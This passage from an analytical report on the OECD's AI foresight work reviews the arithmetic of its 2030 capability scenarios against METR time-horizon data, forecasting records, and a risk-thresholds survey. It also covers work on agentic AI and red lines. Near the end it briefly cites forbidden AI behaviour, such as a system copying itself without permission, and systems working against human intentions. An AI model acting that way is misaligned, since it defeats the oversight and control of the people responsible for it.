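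The staff evidently divided 585 hours by 24 to get 24 days. But METR counts the hours people spend on a task, and 585 hours is about 73 eight-hour working days. That is more than three months of full-time work, compared with "roughly a month" in the scenario's story.

For "Slows", the annex says that the doubling time will slow "by 30% for each doubling". If every doubling took 30% longer than seven months, or 9.1 months, there would be 6.15 of them by mid-2030. The horizon would then reach 163 hours, almost seven days by the clock. The published figure of two days only makes sense if the delay compounds:

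| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.6 hours |
| 2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 9.1 hours |
| 3 | 11.8 | 27.9 | 18.3 hours |
| 4 | 15.4 | 43.3 | 36.5 hours |
| 5 | 20.0 | 63.3 | Not complete by mid-2030 |

After four doublings, 12.7 months remain, enough for about 63% of a fifth doubling. This brings the horizon to 57 hours, or 2.4 days of 24 hours each.

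In "Accelerates", each doubling is 10% faster than the one before. The formula gives roughly 90,000 hours by mid-2030, but Hobbs and colleagues stop at one month because they expect the measure to break down beyond that. They call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. The scenario would come about in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each were 3% faster.

All these figures are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, GPT-5's software horizon was only 26 minutes, and eight doublings would take it to about 111 hours instead of 585.

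### How the scenarios compare with AI in late 2026

The length of software tasks that AI can complete has since grown faster than in any of the four scenarios. METR published new results in November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The task length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

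If a work week is 40 hours, this is almost nine times the "Stalls" figure for 2030. "Slows" would not reach 40 hours until the second half of 2029. The horizon would have to grow by only half a doubling in the next three and a half years to match the 57 hours that "Slows" gives for mid-2030. Even the "Accelerates" formula, counted from November 2025, gives only about 8 hours for November 2026.

The exact number is uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. METR has also changed the test since the OECD took its baseline. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and it added much longer ones for the November update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present that update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that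 capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed doubling times by less than 10%. If the work-week estimate were too high by that factor, the true horizon would still be about 17 hours, far above the horizon in "Stalls".

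The statistician William Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that software tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The OECD's software projection starts above this range, but its projections for computer use, web navigation and simulated robotics start at around two minutes. If the same pattern holds for those tasks, part of their projected growth would require little improvement in AI capability.

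The "Stalls" scenario also looks out of date on computer use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, taking about 40 minutes per task. Although that is the model's time rather than a person's, such tasks are unlikely to be the three-minute jobs the scenario describes.

The results are much weaker for work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are easier to train where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and Hobbs and colleagues had expected the fastest progress there.

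"Stalls" is therefore no longer credible for software, and "Slows" is hard to defend. Progress in metacognition and critical thinking could still slow, and the software tests provide little evidence about social interaction or robotics. The long horizons also do not confirm "Accelerates", which requires human-level scores on seven of the nine indicators. Progress could still stop in 2027, as the staff themselves mention, but at a much higher level than "Stalls" describes.

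### Would probabilities have helped?

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the scenarios because they considered the uncertainties too great. They reported that the interviewed experts expected AI in 2030 to perform at about the level of "Slows" or "Continues", although all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. That central expectation already looks too low for software.

In June 2024, the OECD announced an exercise with Hypermind to compare the estimates of experts and superforecasters. The exercise could have supplied numerical estimates for the scenarios, but the summaries of the next two meetings mention no results, and the 2026 paper does not list it among its inputs. It may have been left unfinished or kept internal.

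A similar comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, does have results. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts on 172 questions, and the answers to 38 are now known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given 2.3%, and experts 8.6%, to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

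The forecasters expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple extrapolation of current trends. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the extrapolation either.

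This supports the OECD's use of trends alongside interviews, though trends can also mislead. With a seven-month doubling time, the software horizon would have been about 7.5 hours in November 2026, not 40. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who knew the trend well, allowed for some acceleration in a January 2026 forecast. Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

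Leaving out probabilities protected the OECD from this kind of error, but it gives a ministry with a limited budget no guidance on how much to spend preparing for each scenario. A range of estimates that showed the extent of disagreement would have been more useful than no estimates.

### Are the scenarios just a straight line?

The objection from March 2025 still applies to the four main scenarios. No score falls from one scenario to the next, and the staff assume that abilities keep advancing at roughly their current relative speeds. To allow for other patterns, they added two variants to each scenario.

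In "Forgetful AI", a variant of "Continues", developers fail to give AI a good substitute for continuous learning. The score for knowledge, learning and memory is 3 instead of 4. Social interaction, which depends on remembering people, and problem solving, which depends on context, also drop by a level. Such a system could carry out long tasks and produce good creative work, but it would tend to fail at jobs that required it to retain something new. This scenario is close to the "mediocre futures" that a member proposed in 2024.

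Five other variants also change the balance between abilities: "AI as a Narrow Tool", "Simple AI Agents", "Simple Robots", "Socially-Limited AI" and "Digital-Only AI". The remaining two, "Artificial General Intelligence" and "Superintelligence", continue the progression to higher levels of ability. AGI, which had divided the group, scores 5 on every scale and so became a variant of the most extreme scenario.

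The variants address the objection only for abilities. The OECD's scales would hardly distinguish between two systems that both scored 5 throughout, even if one followed human intentions and the other worked against them. The staged plan left alignment, adoption and control of the leading models to later work. That was a reasonable way to finish the paper, but those variables largely determine what governments need to do.

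British officials included them from the start. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five scenarios based on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. For the original 2023 version, the officials took two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13.

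The UK scenarios have no probabilities either, but two of them differ sharply despite having the same technical progress. AI advances slowly in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt it and security measures contain most of the harm, while in "Open Frontier" adoption is significant and those measures are less able to contain the harm. AI progress doesn't stop altogether in any of the five scenarios. The officials concluded in June 2026 that capabilities will continue to increase, and the software results since then support that conclusion.

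## How the results reach the OECD AI Principles and government policy

The OECD cannot make laws. Its main instrument on AI is a standard that governments have promised to follow, so the foresight work can influence policy either by changing that standard or by reaching officials directly.

### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. Its ten parts are known as the OECD AI Principles. The first five are values for everyone involved with AI, and the other five are recommendations to governments. The table pairs the principles with policy priorities from the expert group's 2024 report. The pairings are rough, and some priorities would fit in more than one row.

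| Principle | Subject | Related priority in the 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Inclusive growth, well-being and sustainability | Targeted action to obtain benefits |
| 1.2 | Rule of law, human rights, fairness and privacy | A stronger role for civil society |
| 1.3 | Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of key information |
| 1.4 | Robustness, security and safety | |
| 1.5 | Accountability | Risk management; clearer liability rules |
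| 2.1 | Investment in AI research | Research on AI safety |
| 2.2 | An inclusive environment for developing AI | Limits on concentration of power |
| 2.3 | Policies that work together across borders | |
| 2.4 | Skills and preparation for changes in work | Education and retraining |
| 2.5 | International co-operation | Less harmful competition |

Red lines are the one priority without a good match in the AI Principles. Under Principle 1.4, AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks, but this is a standard for how systems perform and doesn't rule out any particular use.

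The Recommendation is not legally binding. The law firm Cuatrecasas (2024) describes it as a political commitment by the countries that adhere to it. At the end of 2023, these were the 38 OECD members and eight others, including Brazil, Egypt and Ukraine. The Council asks its digital policy committee to report regularly on what countries have done, but does not impose penalties.

### What led to the 2024 revision

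The Council changed the definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. On 3 May 2024 it revised the Principles more broadly. Under the new text, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that behave badly or risk causing undue harm. The text also addresses misuse and disinformation and explicitly mentions environmental sustainability.

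Several of these changes match risks that the expert group rated highly, but the group's report cannot have caused the changes because it came out six months later. The survey results could still have reached the drafters informally. The group had been working since July 2023, and the same AI policy staff served both the group and AIGO, the working party of government delegates.

In its report to the Council, the OECD (2024) lists the evidence behind the revision: its database of national policies, two earlier reports on implementation and a questionnaire sent to AIGO delegates in December 2023. The list does not include the expert group's survey. The questionnaire used questions from a G7 survey to ask about the main opportunities and risks of advanced AI, so governments gave their own views of the risks. The next report to the Council is probably the best opportunity for the foresight results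 to enter the text.

### Review by government delegates

The 2024 report went to the expert group for comments and then to AIGO for review. During this process, its wording became more cautious than that of the solutions members had preferred in September 2023. Under the final list, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) reprint in *Steering AI's Future*, governments need only consider restricting red-line uses, and they may either "require or promote" disclosure for some types of system. The delegates may have asked for the softer wording, or the staff or the experts may have chosen it.

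According to the OECD summary, the co-chairs and staff proposed in June 2024 to use formal publications for subjects on which members agree, and working papers and blog posts for quicker, more exploratory work. A Council Recommendation commits the countries that adhere to it, but a working paper, such as the one with the 2030 scenarios, cannot be quoted as an official OECD view, even if delegates have commented on it.

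### The Global Strategy Group meeting

Some of the group's work reached senior officials more directly. The Global Strategy Group, an OECD forum on long-term issues, discussed the future of global AI governance on 15 and 16 October 2024. According to the OECD, Canada and Greece co-chaired the meeting, which focused particularly on emerging and developing economies. Countries outside the OECD and representatives of business and trade unions joined the first part. The member countries then met separately to discuss what the OECD should do.

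According to an OECD (2024) paper for the meeting, the discussion followed four scenarios built on two dimensions: safety and responsibility, and inclusion and access. The best scenario achieved both and the worst achieved neither. In each of the other two, governments pursued one at the expense of the other.

In November, co-chair Michael Schönstein told the expert group that its scenarios had been a key input. The OECD summary links this remark to the group's November 2023 scenario exercise. The OECD had also drawn on its own analysis and consulted scientists, companies and other international organisations.

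Officials could use the scenarios to see what they would lose by neglecting safety or access. But the two dimensions, like the group's 2023 descriptions, leave out how capable AI becomes. The OECD says the meeting helped shape its strategic direction on AI. That claim is hard to check because the discussion was informal and held under the Chatham House Rule.

### Foresight as part of anticipatory governance

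*Steering AI's Future*, by Perset and her co-authors, uses an OECD framework for governing new technologies to describe how foresight and the AI Principles are supposed to work together. The framework has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. The Principles supply the values. Foresight is part of strategic intelligence, meaning information that supports long-term decisions, and the Expert Group on AI Futures is the paper's main example.

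A government would start with a value such as safety, use scenarios to find developments that could threaten it, and test its current rules against them. If the rules failed, it could try out new ones in a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under supervision with some legal requirements lifted, typically for about six months. It would also monitor which developments were happening. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is a tool for this, but Perset and colleagues acknowledge that it relied entirely on media reports and was probably incomplete.

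The digital policy committee approved the paper in December 2024, which gives it more standing than a staff working paper, but it mostly describes existing projects. The sandboxes it cites in Norway, Singapore and Spain are real policies, but the paper doesn't trace any of them to a foresight exercise.

### The International AI Safety Report

The 2026 scenarios also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. The report belongs to a series that began with the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and gives governments a scientific assessment of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the series, presented a draft of the first full edition to the expert group in November 2024. One of its findings was that experts disagree about some risks mainly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds, a difference that scenarios of AI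 capabilities address directly.

The safety report is a good route to policymakers because governments commissioned it and many of their officials read it. But Bengio was also one of the nine experts OECD staff interviewed for the scenarios. If the two publications agree about the pace of AI, that is not independent confirmation, because one draws on the other and both draw on Bengio.

### From a suggestion to a survey: risk thresholds

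In June 2024, some members of the expert group asked for work on thresholds, the limits above which developers must take extra precautions. Existing thresholds were often expressed as an amount of computing power, and outside experts had criticised them as arbitrary. One member suggested surveying experts outside the group, particularly in universities and civil society, because governments already consulted companies regularly.

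The public consultation opened a month later and the survey followed in September. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people, including 111 researchers from outside the OECD's network. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

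| Type of threshold | What it measures | Average support for having it | Preferred response when a system exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Computing power used to train the model | 0.28 | Assess the risks further (0.97) |
| Capability | What the model can do, and whether protections are adequate | 1.13 | Add protections (1.23) |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | 1.07 | Examine the system further before release (1.49) |
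| Red line | Capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the protections | 1.01 | Tell the company's board (1.38); pause development (1.27) |

Participants most strongly supported the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and, less strongly, letting governments alone do so (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include researchers, civil society and affected people. They were neutral (0.00) on a strict rule such as forbidding the release of any system above a risk threshold, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably.

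Participants in the consultation disagreed most about thresholds based on computing power. Computing power is easy to measure, but efficient new methods can produce a dangerous model with less of it. Of the 45 participants, 26 said that compute thresholds should only complement other kinds. Ten suggested using scenario planning, the expert group's speciality, to choose thresholds.

Participants from companies leaned against using compute thresholds to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others leaned in favour (0.79). Company participants were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). These differences fit the companies' interests, but the sample was probably small. The published averages are all multiples of 1/12 for company participants and 1/33 for the rest, which suggests that the comparison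 covered as few as 12 people from companies and 33 others.

The most basic objection to the survey is that it included no question on whether thresholds are a suitable tool. Schuett and colleagues concede that this omission may have made thresholds seem desirable. When the expert group discussed the early results in November 2024, some members argued that thresholds make sense where danger rises steeply past a certain point, as with speed limits, but not everywhere. Others pointed out that measuring a risk is a scientific task, while deciding how much risk to accept is a matter of values. A survey can record experts' preferences on that decision, but their expertise gives them no special authority to make it.

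The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute continued the discussion at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post about the session, compares AI with aviation, where American regulators accept no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. AI developers have few records of past accidents from which to calculate such a figure, and their systems have many more uses than an aircraft. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when regulators began to discuss thresholds for it.

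The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the survey in August 2025, fourteen months after the original suggestion. Three of the survey's six authors worked for the OECD. The survey gives governments evidence about what experts support, but it doesn't propose specific thresholds. The EU had set a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations in its AI Act before the survey began.

### AI agents, red lines and safety by design

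In November 2024, the expert group considered three projects for 2025. One would analyse AI agents and develop a way to classify them. Another would look for technically achievable and politically feasible red lines in high-risk industries. The third would collect methods for making AI systems safe by design.

Members had worried since June about duplicating others' work, especially that of the AI safety institutes that several governments were setting up. Co-chair Francesca Rossi had proposed that the group's work be "narrow, deep, and unique". In November, members agreed that their advantage was in foresight methods, particularly scenarios. This was a sensible choice, because a large volunteer group cannot test models directly as safety institutes can. It also moved the group further from the detailed rules that governments have to write.

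By March 2025, only one of the three projects remained, the work on agents, alongside the new capability scenarios. The OECD summary of that month's meeting does not mention the other two. The work on agents led to the OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published in February 2026. It defines AI agents as systems that use tools and act with some autonomy to reach goals. "Agentic AI" generally means several such agents that divide up a complex task and work on it over longer periods with little supervision. The paper also presents data on how many people use agents. The classification that the group had planned has not yet appeared. In a post about the paper, the OECD lists categories based on autonomy, area of use and scale of impact as possible future work.

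Definitions help countries write compatible rules, but companies were already selling agents when the paper appeared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares eleven regulatory and policy frameworks, including the OECD Recommendation, and concludes that none adequately addresses the design decisions that determine whether an agentic system causes harm. The 2024 revision of the Recommendation does, however, require ways to override a system, which applies to agents as well as chatbots.

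Red lines and safety by design reappeared on the OECD's website in September 2025, in a post supporting an outside campaign. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* calls for an international agreement by the end of 2026. It distinguishes forbidden uses, such as mass surveillance, from forbidden behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission. Developers would have to prove before release that their systems will not engage in forbidden behaviour. The post acknowledges that developers of today's language models probably could not prove this, and argues that they should then build systems differently. It carries a notice that these are not official OECD views. In December 2025, participants at another organisation's meeting took up the same campaign, according to The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report*.

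### Did policy change?

Many governments use the OECD's work on AI, but the clearest examples involve the Principles rather than foresight. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the Principles for their national AI strategies. In 2023, Norway's sovereign wealth fund said it would ask companies to manage AI risks in line with them. In its report to the Council, the OECD also counts some 850 policy initiatives from adhering countries and the EU as signs of commitment. This is weaker evidence because countries report their own initiatives and would have adopted many of them anyway.

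The strongest law on red lines is the EU AI Act, which bans practices such as public social scoring. The European Commission proposed bans in 2021, and the EU adopted the Act several months before the expert group's report came out. The OECD did influence the Act through its revised definition of an AI system, which the EU used. Government delegates had approved that definition in October 2023 as part of their work on the Principles.

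The OECD has itself acted on disclosure by running a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 to guide developers of advanced AI. Organisations use the framework to describe how they govern AI and manage its risks. It is now in its second version, according to *Projects*, a web page by Eunseo Choi, an OECD analyst and co-author of the thresholds survey. In July 2026, the OECD published a blog post on how the software company Salesforce expects the framework to make AI governance less fragmented.

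The framework puts one of the group's ten priorities into practice. But the G7 had started the process before the group published its list, and the Principles had called for transparency since 2019. Reporting is voluntary, and companies describe their own practices. Participants in the thresholds survey wanted outsiders to be able to check such claims.
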